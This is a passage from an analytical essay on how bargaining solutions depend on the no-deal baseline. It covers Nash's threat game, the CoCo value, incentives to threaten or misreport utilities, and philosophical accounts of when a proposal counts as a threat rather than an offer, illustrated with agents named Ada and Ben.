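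Van Damme and Lang prove that correlation between fallbacks doesn't change this if the frontier is a straight line and every combination of fallbacks has some probability, however small. Correlation does give the players some evidence about each other. If Ada's fallback is usually high when Ben's is low, a Ben with a low fallback has reason to believe her when she claims a high one. But the bargainers always divide the same total, so reporting a fallback becomes a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each player can guarantee itself a certain amount in this game. No type of player will report honestly for less, and none can expect more, because the guaranteed amounts already use up the total. Each player therefore expects the same payoff whatever its fallback is.

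A curved or bent frontier leaves more room for fallbacks to matter. In an example from van Damme and Lang, a compromise is worth 0.7 to each player, and each player's favourite outcome is worth 1 to them and 0 to the other. A rule can discourage false claims to a strong position by replacing the compromise with a gamble between the two extremes, which is worth only about 0.5, though each of its outcomes is still on the frontier. Players with strong positions then expect about 0.75 and those with weak positions about 0.58. Such cases require correlated fallbacks and at least three types of each player. With three or more players, correlation can make fallbacks matter even on a straight frontier.

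Acausal traders don't send reports, and the theorem assumes that an agent doesn't treat its own dishonesty as evidence about the other's. An agent who reasons evidentially might be honest because lying would suggest that others lie too. An agent who can predict the other in detail would learn its fallback directly. For agents who can do neither, the result supports averaging over a common prior. If Ada and Ben both think her fallback is equally likely to be 4 or 5, they use 4.5 and she gets 6.25 in either case, so the terms don't depend on anything that only she knows.

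But a fixed split has to be acceptable to every type. Suppose one agent has a fallback of 7 and the other has 4, and each is equally likely to be the one with 7. A deal is worth 12 in total, 1 more than their combined fallbacks. The averaged baseline is (5.5, 5.5), so each gets 6, and the agent with the fallback of 7 will refuse. No other fixed split works, because it would have to give both agents at least 7. Van Damme and Lang show that a rule can get around this by imposing disagreement whenever both claim the same fallback. Honest agents would never trigger this penalty, but someone would have to hear the claims and enforce it.

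## Incentives to make the no-deal outcome worse, or look worse

Ada and Ben each get a better deal when their own no-deal outcome is good and the other's is bad, so each has a reason to change those outcomes or misrepresent them.

Ben can also get a better deal by less drastic means than Harm. In the variant where Ada likes the forests he plants, the baseline is (6, 4) and he gets only 5. Suppose he has another hobby that is worth 3.9 to him and nothing to her. If he would switch to that hobby without a deal, the baseline is (4, 3.9) and he gets 5.95. The switch lowers his no-deal payoff by 0.1, but since the deal goes ahead, he never bears that loss and ends up 0.95 better off.

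### Nash's threat game

Nash built this incentive into his theory in 1953. In the first stage of his game, each player picks a threat, which is an action or a lottery over actions. In the second stage, knowing both threats, they play the Nash demand game, and if their demands are incompatible, both must carry out their threats. The second stage leads to Nash's bargaining solution, with the result of the two threats as the disagreement point. Because the players can foresee this, each picks the threat that leads to the best deal for itself.

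If Ada and Ben can split the 12 in any way, each pair of threats leads to the deal shown in the table, with Ada's payoff first.

| | Ben threatens Own | Ben threatens Share | Ben threatens Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada threatens Own | 6, 6 | 8, 4 | 3.5, 8.5 |
| Ada threatens Share | 4, 8 | 6, 6 | 1.5, 10.5 |

Ada does better threatening Own whatever Ben threatens, and Ben does better threatening Harm whatever Ada threatens. The threat point is therefore (−2, 3), and the deal gives Ada 3.5 and Ben 8.5. Compared with Own, Harm widens the gap between their fallback payoffs by 5, which raises Ben's payoff from the deal by half that amount, 2.5.

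Nash also derived this result from axioms. He kept conditions like those behind his 1950 solution and added two more, which Treutlein restates. The first is that taking strategies away from a player never makes the game worth more to that player. The second is that, for each player, at least one way of restricting both sides to a single strategy doesn't make the game worth more to that player.

Once each side has only one threat, the 1950 solution applies. Limiting Ben to Harm can't help him, so the full game is worth at least as much to him as this smaller one. The smaller game has two pairs of threats, which give him 8.5 and 10.5, so the full game is worth at least 8.5 to him. By the same argument, restricting Ada to Own shows that the full game is worth at least 3.5 to her. These amounts add up to 12, so they must be exactly what the players get.

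Without transfers, Harm doesn't benefit Ben, because Nash's solution from (−2, 3) is still (6, 6). If Harm reduced Ada's payoff by 10 instead of 6, the threat point would be (−6, 3) and Nash's solution would be (4.5, 6.5). An agent whose available harm is too mild to improve its deal therefore has a reason to look for a more severe one.

### A deal worse than no deal

In Treutlein's game, which has an equilibrium at (3, 3) and a threat point at (−3, 2), a threat benefits the player who makes it even without transfers. Each player can cooperate or pursue its own goals, and player 2 can also harm player 1. The table shows the payoffs, with player 1's first.

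| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 pursues own goals | Player 2 harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Player 1 pursues own goals | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players pursue their own goals, and with that as the disagreement point, Nash's solution is (4, 4). In the threat game, player 1 still threatens to pursue its own goals, but player 2 threatens to harm player 1, which gives a threat point of (-3, 2). Between (4, 4) and (2, 5) on the Pareto frontier, player 1 loses 2 units for every unit player 2 gains. At (4, 4), the product of the players' gains over the threat point is 7 × 2 = 14. The product is largest at (2.5, 4.75), where it is 5.5 × 2.75, or about 15.1, so the solution moves there. Treutlein gives the solution as (5.5, 2.75), but these are the gains over the threat point, not the payoffs.

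Neither player can do better with another threat. If player 1 threatened to cooperate, the deal would be (2, 5), and if player 2 threatened to pursue its own goals, the deal would be (4, 4). Yet player 1 ends up with 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if neither player had thought of a deal. Player 1 should refuse if it expects player 2 to go back to its own goals after a refusal. The deal makes sense only if player 2 really would give up 1 unit to make player 1 lose 6.

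Treutlein thinks that a threat point still exists with more than two players but may not be unique. Agents who accept Nash's reasoning could therefore still settle on different threats.

### The CoCo value

When agents can transfer value one for one, they can find the result of the threat game by splitting a two-player game into two simpler ones. In the cooperative game, both players get the average of their two payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive game, each player gets half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player's result is the most it can get in the cooperative game plus what it gets in the competitive game when both play well. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, call this the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value.

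The cooperative game is worth 6 each to Ada and Ben. In the competitive game, Ada's best choice is Own and Ben's is Harm, so the difference between their payoffs is −2 − 3 = −5. Ada gets half of this, −2.5, and Ben gets 2.5. Adding the two games gives a CoCo value of (3.5, 8.5), the same as in the threat game. Kalai and Kalai show that when payoffs are transferable, Nash's solution agrees with the others that let players choose their threats.

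In one example of the CoCo value, each side's best threat is what it would have done anyway, so neither has to set out to harm the other. Two hot-dog sellers must each set up at the airport, where 40 people a day buy hot dogs, or at the beach, where 100 do. The first makes $1 on each hot dog and the second makes $2, and they split the customers if they choose the same place. Without a deal, both go to the beach, where the first earns $50 and the second $100. Together they earn the most, $240, if the first goes to the airport and the second has the beach to himself. The CoCo value is $95 for the first and $145 for the second, so the second takes the beach and pays the first $55.

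*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (Diffractor, 2022) points out that sharing gains by the CoCo value encourages everyone to invent worse ways to hurt each other, only to improve their terms. Suppose you gain an option that costs you nothing and that someone else would pay $1,000 to avoid. The difference between your fallback and theirs grows by $1,000, and the CoCo value gives you half of that increase, so you can demand $500 for not using the option.

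If the first hot-dog seller found a free way to cost his rival $1,000 a day, his CoCo value would rise from $95 to $595, even if he never used it. The rival's value would fall from $145 to −$355, so the rival would hand over everything he earned plus another $355.

This result relies on an axiom that Kalai and Kalai call monotonicity in actions, under which removing one of a player's actions can't increase that player's value. Nash's axiom about taking strategies away is the same condition. In a shorter note, *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011), they defend it by imagining an arbiter, who would naturally reward players for revealing more options, or at least not punish them, because the arbiter can then find the largest total. This is a good reason not to punish players for revealing that they can help, but a much weaker reason to reward them for revealing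 that they can do harm, since sabotage adds nothing to the total.

Diffractor also gives a case where having fewer options helps. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If your car never had a steering wheel, a sensible opponent will swerve and you will do well. If you then get one, the opponent can demand that you swerve some of the time. So a reasonable rule doesn't have to satisfy the axiom.

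The incentive remains when there are more than two agents. Diffractor describes the many-player version as a set of contests in which everyone splits into two groups, each trying to maximise its own total minus the other group's. Kohlberg and Neyman's *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) gives a formula for a value of this kind, with threats between groups, and shows that it matches Kalai and Kalai's solution when there are two players. An agent's ability to hurt others then improves its terms through every group it might join.

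### Threats and real strength

Esteban and Sákovics note that Nash's model needs an umpire to make players carry out their threats if talks fail. The umpire lets a player improve its share by making a threat it would rather not carry out, because its willingness to carry out the threat is never tested. *Commitments to threat strategies in Nash bargaining* (1993) makes the related point that committing to a threat is in principle voluntary, and extends Nash's model accordingly.

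Esteban and Sákovics's theory has no umpire. If the two sides fail to agree, a conflict follows in which each does whatever is best for itself. The theory also applies the conflict again to whatever is still in dispute. In the inheritance example, a fight over the ten euros would leave the siblings with 2 and 1 euros, so neither will accept less. That leaves seven euros in dispute, and a fight over those would also go two to one. Each further round goes the same way, so the siblings end up with about 6.67 and 3.33 euros. Nash's solution would split the seven euros evenly and give them 5.5 and 4.5.

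Esteban and Sákovics's theory removes the incentive to bluff but strengthens the incentive to be good at fighting. Suppose the stronger sibling found a better lawyer, so that a fight would leave the siblings with 2.5 and 0.5 euros. Nash's solution would give them 6 and 4, and this theory would give them about 8.33 and 1.67. The better lawyer gains the stronger sibling half a euro under Nash's solution and about 1.67 euros under this theory.

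Acquiring the means to fight usually takes resources, which can be entirely wasted. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) studies two agents who dispute a piece of land. Each divides its effort between making guns and producing goods. More guns give an agent a better chance of winning a fight, which raises its fallback, but leave less effort for production. The agents then divide the land without fighting, using a rule that both knew in advance.

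Anbarci and colleagues compared three rules: equal gains, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and equal sacrifice. Equal sacrifice starts from the best payoff each agent could get if the other got only its fallback, and makes both agents fall short of it by the same amount. The researchers proved that two identical agents make the most guns under equal gains, fewer under Kalai–Smorodinsky and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Identical agents get half the land each under every rule, so the extra guns gain them nothing, and both are worst off under equal gains and best off under equal sacrifice.

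The rules differ in how directly they use the fallbacks. Under equal gains, an extra gun directly raises its owner's claim, while both agents share the resulting loss of surplus. Under equal sacrifice, making a gun lowers its owner's best possible payoff and helps the owner only by lowering the other agent's. Anbarci and colleagues didn't analyse Nash's solution mathematically because it is harder to compare with the others, but in their simulations it behaved most like Kalai–Smorodinsky.

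The ranking is less certain when the agents differ. In simulations with large differences between them, equal gains and Kalai–Smorodinsky were never best for both agents, and sometimes no rule was. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, a later study of the same problem, adds trade between the two sides. If the gains from trade are large, equal gains or equal sacrifice can lead to no arming, while Nash's solution always leads to some arming.

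Anbarci and colleagues suggest that norms against threats, which can look hypocritical when everyone is armed, may do some good by making the division less sensitive to fallbacks. But choosing equal sacrifice wouldn't help agents who can transfer value one for one. Each agent's best possible payoff is then the total minus the other's fallback, so equal sacrifice gives the same split as all the other rules. The ranking of the rules depends on the curved frontier in their model, where each additional piece of land is worth less than the one before.

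The running example without Harm shows the waste in such a case. Suppose Ada and Ben can each spend 1 on a device that lowers the other's fallback by 6. If neither builds one, they get 6 each. If only Ben builds one, the total falls to 11 and the baseline is (−2, 3), so Ada gets 3 and he gets 8. If both build one, the total is 10 and they get 5 each. Each does better by building the device whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. This is a second prisoner's dilemma, in addition to the one the deal was supposed to solve.

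### Lying about what a deal is worth

An agent that can't make the no-deal outcome worse for the other might still make that outcome look better for itself. It could exaggerate its fallback or understate what it would get from the deals on offer.

Armstrong's *In the Pareto world liars prosper* shows that this is a general problem. If a rule always picks an outcome that is efficient according to the utilities players report, then under a few further assumptions a player can sometimes gain by lying. The proof uses two diagrams, one with the true utilities and one with the utilities after a player misreports them. A reader objected that most of the relevant outcomes in the second diagram seem to give the liar less than 0.95, the payoff it was trying to beat. The reply was that this is true only on the false scale, and that the same outcomes are worth more than 0.95 on the liar's true scale.

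An argument with three outcomes leads to a similar result. Ada's favourite is worth 1 to her and 0 to Ben, Ben's favourite is worth 1 to him and 0 to Ada, and a compromise may be worth more to one of them than to the other. Suppose a rule always picks an efficient outcome and gives Ada and Ben equal payoffs if their reports mirror each other.

If both report that the compromise is worth 0.7, the rule must choose the compromise. If both report 0.2, the rule tosses a coin between their two favourites, because that gives each an expected 0.5.

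Suppose Ada reports 0.7 and Ben reports 0.2. The compromise is still inefficient, because a lottery that picks Ada's favourite three times out of four gives them 0.75 and 0.25. The rule therefore has to use a lottery between the favourites, and that lottery must be a fair coin. If Ada's chance were below a half, she could get the fair coin by reporting 0.2. If it were above a half, she would gain by reporting 0.7 when she really valued the compromise at 0.2.

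Finally, suppose Ada reports 0.7 and the compromise is worth 0.4 to Ben. He can get the coin toss, worth 0.5 to him, by reporting 0.2. To keep him honest, the rule must give him at least 0.5, and the only efficient way to do that is to replace the compromise with his favourite at least one time in six. But then a Ben who values the compromise at 0.7 will report 0.4 and get at least 0.75. So under any efficient rule that treats Ada and Ben equally, someone can gain by lying. Equal treatment is a necessary condition for this result, because a rule that always gave Ada her favourite would be efficient and nobody could gain by lying.

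Armstrong (2013) argues in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* that having an outsider fix the baseline doesn't stop agents from gaining by lying about their preferences, since his diagrams never depended on where the default was. Under Nash's solution, Kalai–Smorodinsky and his own rule, a liar who knows everyone's preferences can get any single outcome that the rule could accept over the default. It only has to understate the value of all the other outcomes until they look unacceptable.

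Suppose Ada and Ben have agreed on (4, 4) as the default and have two possible deals, (6, 6) and (4.5, 7.5). If both are honest, Nash's solution is (6, 6). If Ben claims that (6, 6) is worth −3 to him, the solution becomes (4.5, 7.5), and Ada gets only half a unit more than the default, although she insisted on a fair share of the gains. If he instead claimed it was worth just under 4, the solution would be a lottery between the two deals. Armstrong concludes that measuring fairness from a default doesn't protect against this kind of lie. If both players lie this way, they usually end up at the default and lose all the gains.

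His follow-up post, *Lying in negotiations*, suggests that only variants of the random dictator are immune to lying, and that a rule becomes easier to exploit as it allows more gains from trade. Ada and Ben would have no reason to lie under a random dictator rule, but without transfers it gives them only (5, 5) on average. They would lose half of the gain from (4, 4) to (6, 6), which is a lot to give up to prevent lying.

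### Changing what one wants

Besides lying, Ben could change what he actually wants. A commenter on Diffractor's post observed that if the disagreement point is a Nash equilibrium, agents have an extra reason to change their preferences before bargaining, to move the equilibrium closer to the threats they would have liked to make.

A small change in Ben's tastes, so that he enjoyed Harm slightly more than Own, would make the stand-alone baseline jump and raise his share from 6 to about 9. This is more than the 8.5 he gets from the threat point, because he would no longer lose anything by choosing Harm. He would never harm Ada as long as they had a deal, so his new taste wouldn't affect what he did.

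A baseline that excludes Harm because Ben doesn't like it therefore rewards him for learning to like it. The commenter didn't think this was a strong argument against such baselines, because the agents have reasons to misstate their preferences anyway. That is fair if all the rules we are choosing between reward lying. But a changed preference is more robust than a lie, because nobody can expose it as false and Ben will act on it without an umpire making him.

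### When nobody hears the threat

Nash assumed that the two players can discuss their situation and that any agreement between them is enforceable. Ada and Ben can't communicate or make enforceable agreements. Ben can't tell Ada that he would choose Harm, or claim that (6, 6) is worth −3. If the no-deal outcome still influences their deal, it does so through what each would predict about the other's policy, meaning what the other would do in every situation, including ones that never come about.

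This removes most of the opportunity for lying. Armstrong's liar gives false utilities to a procedure that both players follow, but no procedure collects reports from Ada and Ben. Ben could work out the deal as if he had different values and carry out his part of that deal. If Ada works it out from his real values, though, he is failing to do his part of the deal she has in mind. *Lying in negotiations* notes that lying is harder when the other side's utilities are hidden and when one false report has to fool many partners. Both conditions hold in ECL. An agent could still mislead a predictor by planting false evidence about itself, but agents in distant regions have no access to evidence from its region.

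Real changes are harder to dismiss. If Ben really would choose Harm, or has come to like it, a good predictor will know. An agent who only knows how people like Ben tend to reason will also know, if most of them reach the same policy.

Treutlein still doubts that threats matter much in ECL. The threat point assumes that agents can commit to acting against their own interests if there is no agreement, which humans often can't do credibly. It may also lead to agreements that rest on coercion. He thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, so they shouldn't measure their gains from an outcome the other agent has threatened. He finds it plausible that threats are even less relevant to ECL than to ordinary bargaining, since nobody in ECL makes explicit threats. But he grants that they might still matter, since nobody in ECL explicitly bargains either and bargaining is still relevant.

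His own mathematics doesn't rule them out, since Nash's solution measured from the threat point is also a dependency equilibrium. The proof has to show that no agent could get more by abandoning the deal while the others carried out their threats. Suppose one could. If it had chosen that same action as its threat, its disagreement payoff would have been higher than its payoff from the deal. Nash's solution never gives an agent less than its disagreement payoff, so the new threat would have led to a better deal for that agent. But at the threat point no agent can get a better deal by changing its threat, so this is impossible. Ada, for example, gets 3.5 from the deal and at most −2 if Ben chooses Harm.

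Treutlein thinks this gives the threat outcome some basic plausibility. But the definition puts very few limits on what Ben does when Ada refuses, so the equilibrium shows only that she would be right to accept if she believed the threat, not whether she should believe it.

Diffractor considers it suspicious when the other side picks a harmful fallback only because it expects you to give in, and adds that the other side would regret the choice if negotiations started to fail sometimes. A commenter on Diffractor's post replied that this judges the choice from the point where talks have already failed. An agent following functional decision theory, or updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole policy in advance, judges a policy by its overall results. Going straight in Chicken if bargaining breaks down could well be part of the best policy because of the deals it leads to.

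Occasional failed deals wouldn't deter Ben from choosing Harm as his fallback. Suppose deals fail with probability *f* regardless of his fallback. He then expects 8.5(1 − *f*) + 3*f* with Harm and 6(1 − *f*) + 4*f* with Own, so Harm is better unless more than about 71% of deals fail. Diffractor's argument is much stronger if Ada's refusal depends on Ben's fallback. Suppose she always deals with Ben when his fallback is Own, but when it is Harm she accepts 3.5 only with probability *a*. Harm then gives him 8.5*a* + 3(1 − *a*), which is better than the 6 he gets with Own only if *a* is above 6/11, or about 55%.

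The value of a harmful policy depends on Ada's policy, and she can reason in the same way about her own. If she is known to give in, every Ben has reason to choose Harm as his fallback, and she gets 3.5. If she is known to refuse, most Bens have no reason to choose Harm and she gets 6 from them, but she gets −2 from any Ben who would choose it regardless. Refusing is better for her as long as fewer than about 31% of Bens would choose Harm regardless. This supports Treutlein's view that rational agents should refuse, but only if most of those who would threaten her respond to what she would do. Neither agent moves first, so neither can take the other's policy as given. This leaves open whether a harmful fallback counts as a threat that she should refuse or just as what Ben would do.

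The connection between agents' choices that makes a deal possible can also discourage them from becoming dangerous. Suppose Ada and Ben are each deciding whether to build the devices described earlier, and each matches the other's choice with probability *q*. Building has an expected payoff of 5*q* + 8(1 − *q*) and not building has 6*q* + 3(1 − *q*), so not building is better if *q* is above five sixths. In the original prisoner's dilemma, sharing was better once *q* was above two thirds. Agents whose choices match between two thirds and five sixths of the time would therefore have reason both to cooperate and to arm themselves first.

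In the running example, Ben has less reason to hold back because Ada has no equivalent of Harm, so ruling Harm out gives him no evidence about how she would use such an option. His restraint might be evidence that other agents who could harm him are also holding back, but that favours restraint only if he thinks such agents exist and reason as he does.

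## How the baseline separates threats from offers

Whether Ada should refuse a deal that rests on Harm seems to depend on whether Harm is a threat or just what Ben would do anyway, and she can't tell which from the payoffs alone. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of how threats work, describes two people with $10,000 each. One of them has a button that destroys all of the other's money and costs her $500 to press, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. If he pays, they end up with $11,000 and $9,000. Compared with her pressing the button, she is $1,500 better off and he is $9,000 better off, so the payment looks like a trade that helps them both. Compared with the $10,000 he started with, he has lost $1,000. We can call the demand extortion only if we choose the starting point, where each has $10,000, as the baseline.

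### Nozick's two baselines

Philosophers who study coercion also have to choose a situation to compare outcomes with. On the usual definition, a threat is a proposal to make people worse off than in that situation if they don't comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off than in it if they do. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* traces most of the modern discussion to a 1969 article by Robert Nozick, who called this situation the baseline. He distinguished the expected baseline, which is the normal course of events, from the moral baseline, which is the course of events that morality requires.

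The normal and moral baselines usually agree. Strangers don't normally shoot people for keeping their wallets, and they shouldn't, so "your money or your life" is a threat on either baseline. The baselines disagree in Nozick's best-known example, in which a slave owner beats a slave every morning regardless of how the slave behaves. One day he proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and the slave prefers not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

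Suppose Harm is worth 4.01 to Ben, so he ordinarily chooses it. The expected baseline then gives Ada −2, and relative to that baseline a proposal to spare her is an offer. If morality forbids Harm, the moral baseline gives her 4. Nozick uses the baseline that the recipient prefers, which here is the moral one, so on his account Ben is threatening her.

However, letting the recipient's preference decide counts too many proposals as threats. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives an objection by Harry Frankfurt. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they expected to be, but he is only making a poorer offer. The customers prefer the old prices, so Nozick's rule seems to count the increase as a threat. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which compares what happens to the recipient with what would happen without the proposer's contribution.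 Without the merchant there would be no goods to buy, so even a high price is an offer. Without Ben, Ada has 4, so Harm is a threat whether or not Ben enjoys it.

The moral baseline also requires the two sides to agree about their duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describe a passer-by who could easily save a drowning person. If refusing wouldn't violate that person's rights, the passer-by could demand an exorbitant fee without making a threat. The forum post *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* describes a passer-by who wants $1,000 to pull a child out of a pond, and judges that this does seem like blackmail. It also mentions firefighters' strikes, in which the city and the union accuse each other of endangering the public. If people in one city can't agree on who is threatening whom, distant agents with different values probably won't either.

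Kiener reports that critics of moralised accounts also call them circular. If a proposal is coercive only when it is wrong, we can't explain why it is wrong by pointing out that it is coercive. Bargainers face a similar problem, because they want a baseline to help them find a fair division, but one based on what the agents owe each other already assumes a view of what is fair. The circularity is only partial, since Ada and Ben could agree on a duty not to harm without agreeing on how to share gains. But that duty would have to come from outside the bargain.

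Some philosophers define coercion without appealing to morality. Kiener describes David Zimmerman's view, which measures threats from the normal course of events but holds that offers can also coerce, for instance when someone offers badly paid work while preventing the other person from finding work elsewhere. Joel Feinberg gave up baselines and asked whether someone must either comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence. His approach may help us judge how much pressure Ada is under, but it doesn't provide a number from which to measure gains.

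### Gauthier's proviso

Gauthier (1986) needed such a starting point because *Morals by Agreement* tries to derive morality from a bargain between rational people. He rejected James Buchanan's proposal to start from the outcome of non-cooperative behaviour and John Harsanyi's proposal to start from the threat point. His own starting position rules out taking advantage of others, which he defined as improving one's own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. He adapted this condition, which he called the proviso, from John Locke's view that people may take land for themselves if they leave enough, and as good, for others.

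Hubin and Lambeth (1988), in *Providing for Rights*, spell out the two conditions in the definition of taking advantage. For Ben to take advantage of Ada, he must worsen her situation, meaning that she would have been better off in his absence. He must also better his own situation through interaction with her, meaning that he does better than he would have in her absence. In Gauthier's example, a person dumps waste in a river and kills many of the fish that a neighbour downstream would have caught. The neighbour is worse off, but the polluter isn't taking advantage, because he would have dumped the same waste if the valley were empty.

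Oddly, Ben doesn't violate the proviso if he carries out Harm. Ada gets −2 instead of the 4 she would have without him, but he also does worse, getting 3 instead of 4. He violates it when he gains from Harm, as he does in the deal measured from the threat point. Ada then gets 3.5 and he gets 8.5, so he does better than the 4 he would have without her, while she does worse than she would without him. This is presumably why Gauthier excluded the threat point, since a bargainer would take that position only to get a better deal.

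If the agents can't transfer value, the deal measured from their security levels gives Ada 5 and Ben about 6.33. Both do better than they would alone, so the deal satisfies the proviso, although Harm has cost Ada 1. As a limit on deals, then, the proviso only requires that Ada get at least 4. The river example also complicates the variant in which Ben's ordinary behaviour costs Ada 2. The proviso is meant to keep the effects of predation out of the bargain, which favours a baseline of (4, 4), but its wording allows (2, 4), because Ben would get 4 whether or not Ada was there.

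Hubin and Lambeth think the proviso is too weak in some cases and too strong in others. One version allows people to worsen another's situation where this is necessary to avoid worsening their own, even if the harm is out of proportion to the loss avoided. If Ben got 4.01 from Harm, he could make Ada 6 worse off to save himself 0.01. The proviso also excuses a cruel slave owner whose slaves would otherwise have belonged to an even crueller one, because the slaves would be no better off without him.

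Conversely, a bounty hunter who returns a fugitive for a fee gains from the fugitive's existence and leaves him worse off, but this seems permissible if the fugitive has injured someone. Hubin and Lambeth suggest that Gauthier could avoid this problem by applying the proviso only to an ideal world where everyone complies with justice. Ada can't assume she lives in such a world, because some Bens might choose Harm regardless.

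If the baseline is how someone would fare in the other agent's absence, it depends on how long an absence we imagine. If we imagine that a father never existed, his child wouldn't exist either, so he could treat the child very badly without making it worse off than the baseline. If we imagine him away for only a moment, the same test implies that almost anyone who loses a competition would have been better off in the winner's absence.

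Viminitz (2016), in *Getting the Baseline Right*, agrees with Gauthier that it is irrational to comply with a division that leaves one worse off, but argues that the baseline should be reaching no agreement rather than never having met. Viminitz's baseline therefore includes Ben's ordinary behaviour, which Gauthier's excludes. Gauthier's baseline protects Ada from a neighbour who enjoys Harm, but it leaves out the benefit she gets from a neighbour who plants forests she likes.

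It is also unclear why Ben should respect the proviso. Gauthier argued that people who maximise their own utility wouldn't carry out costly threats, and that rational agents would want to rule threats out because carrying them out hurts both sides. The first argument fits badly with the rest of his theory, which relies on people committing to act against their immediate interest. The second works for agents who could each hurt the other, but Ada has no equivalent of Harm, so Ben would gain nothing from a mutual ban.

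### Armstrong's extortion model

Armstrong's post *extortion and trade negotiations* tries to distinguish threats from offers by the order of moves. The extorter either leaves the default in place or makes a threat. After a threat, the victim can surrender or resist. If the victim resists, the extorter can carry out the threat or drop it.

Armstrong sets several conditions for this to be extortion. Surrender must be the best outcome for the extorter, or there would be no point in the threat. The victim must prefer the default to surrendering. Carrying out the threat must be worse for the extorter than either the default or dropping the threat. The victim must also be worse off if the threat is carried out than at the default. Armstrong includes this last condition because ordinary negotiation also involves threats. Each side implies that it will walk away if the other rejects its terms, but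 walking away only returns them both to the default.

Ben's use of Harm meets all the conditions if the agents can transfer value one for one and the default is that both choose Own.

| Outcome | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Default: both choose Own | 4 | 4 |
| Ada surrenders and accepts the deal from the threat point | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Ada resists and Ben chooses Harm | −2 | 3 |
| Ada resists and Ben lets it drop | 4 | 4 |

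A smaller demand changes the classification. If Ben uses Harm to get the deal that gives Ada 5 and himself 6.33, she does better by surrendering than at the default of (4, 4), so this isn't extortion. If the default is instead the deal they would make without Harm, (6, 6), she loses 1 by surrendering and it is extortion again. If Harm is worth 4.01 to Ben, he prefers carrying it out to choosing Own, so one of the conditions for extortion fails however little he demands.

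Armstrong concludes that extortion is hard to identify in real life largely because people disagree about the default. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought the default was no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while the Soviets thought countries could by default station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. A union facing a pay cut can say that decent pay is the company's long-standing policy, while the managers can say that the company has always aimed to be profitable and its industry is in decline. If two people who need each other's food and water will both die unless they trade, it isn't clear that "both die" can be the default, since neither would want it.

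Negotiators also try to change what counts as the default. Someone who says that his president is crazy, or that he may not be able to control his army, is asking for help to prevent something he claims not to have chosen. Ben could likewise claim that he did not choose his taste for Harm.

Whether an act counts as a threat or an offer does not settle who is in the right. Armstrong points out that people can extort someone into treating others fairly, and that many of the civil rights movement's boycotts would count as extortion on some views of the default.

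### Three tests in place of a default

People who discussed Armstrong's model suggested ways to tell threats from offers without first agreeing on a default. Three of these methods are simple enough to try on examples.

- The refusal test asks whether the target would do better if everyone knew that it would never respond. If so, the proposal is a threat.
- The absence test asks whether the target would wish that the proposer had never existed. If so, the proposal is a threat.
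- The motive test asks whether the proposer would act the same way if no response were possible. If so, the proposal is an offer, because the proposer is only describing what it would do anyway.

*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* points out that most philosophical accounts since Nozick focus on how the recipient's situation changes. The refusal and absence tests also focus on the recipient, while the motive test focuses on the proposer.

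| Case | Refusal test | Absence test | Motive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection racket | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Insurer | Offer | Offer | Offer |
| Photographer, by chance | Offer | Threat | Offer |
| Photographer, by design | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Boycott | Threat | Offer | Threat |
| Chicken, either driver | Threat | Threat | Unclear |

A gang that charges shopkeepers for not burning down their shops would have no reason to start fires if nobody could pay, and the shopkeepers would be better off without the gang. An insurer also collects money from people who fear fire, but it doesn't cause the fires. A shopkeeper known never to buy insurance goes uninsured, and the insurer would not pay for uninsured damage even if nobody could buy a policy.

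Armstrong's photographer is harder to classify. Suppose he photographs a street and happens to catch two people having an affair. He plans to publish the picture because it is good, but he will withhold it for a fee. If the couple were known never to pay, he would publish it anyway, so they do better by being open to the deal. They would still prefer that he had never existed, because then there would be no picture. Now suppose he waits outside hotels to catch couples who will pay. If nobody ever paid, he would go home, so all three tests count his proposal as a threat.

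Armstrong adds a case between these two. The photographers don't set out to catch couples, but those who avoid the places where couples meet can't make a living, so they change jobs. Each remaining photographer would take the same pictures whether or not a particular couple paid, so his proposal passes the motive test. The proposal also passes the refusal test if only one couple is known never to pay. If all couples were known never to pay, these photographers would go out of business too. Whether they are making threats therefore depends on whether we ask about one couple or about couples in general.

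The protection racket has the same ambiguity. A gang that extorts twenty shops might gain by burning down the one whose owner never pays, because the other nineteen will then pay promptly. That owner would have done better by paying, so the refusal test counts the gang's demand as an offer. If all twenty owners were known never to pay, a fire wouldn't persuade anyone, and the test would count the demand as a threat.

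In the boycott, passengers stop using a bus company until it drops a discriminatory rule, although they would keep riding if they had no hope of changing it. The company would do better if it were known never to give in, because they would then ride. But it doesn't wish that the passengers had never existed, because then it would never have had their fares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people who receive a threat wish that its harmful alternative weren't in force, and the company does wish that. It is glad to have these passengers but sorry about their demand, and the absence test misses the difference. If the passengers would refuse to ride on a segregated bus whether or not the company could change, the boycott becomes an offer on the other two tests as well.

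In Chicken, each driver would do better if known never to swerve, and each would prefer an empty road, so each can call the other's refusal to swerve the threat. The motive test doesn't help, because what a driver would do if the other couldn't respond depends on what the other is certain to do. The driver would swerve if the other were certain to go straight, and go straight if the other were certain to swerve.

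### Do the tests supply the baseline or assume it?

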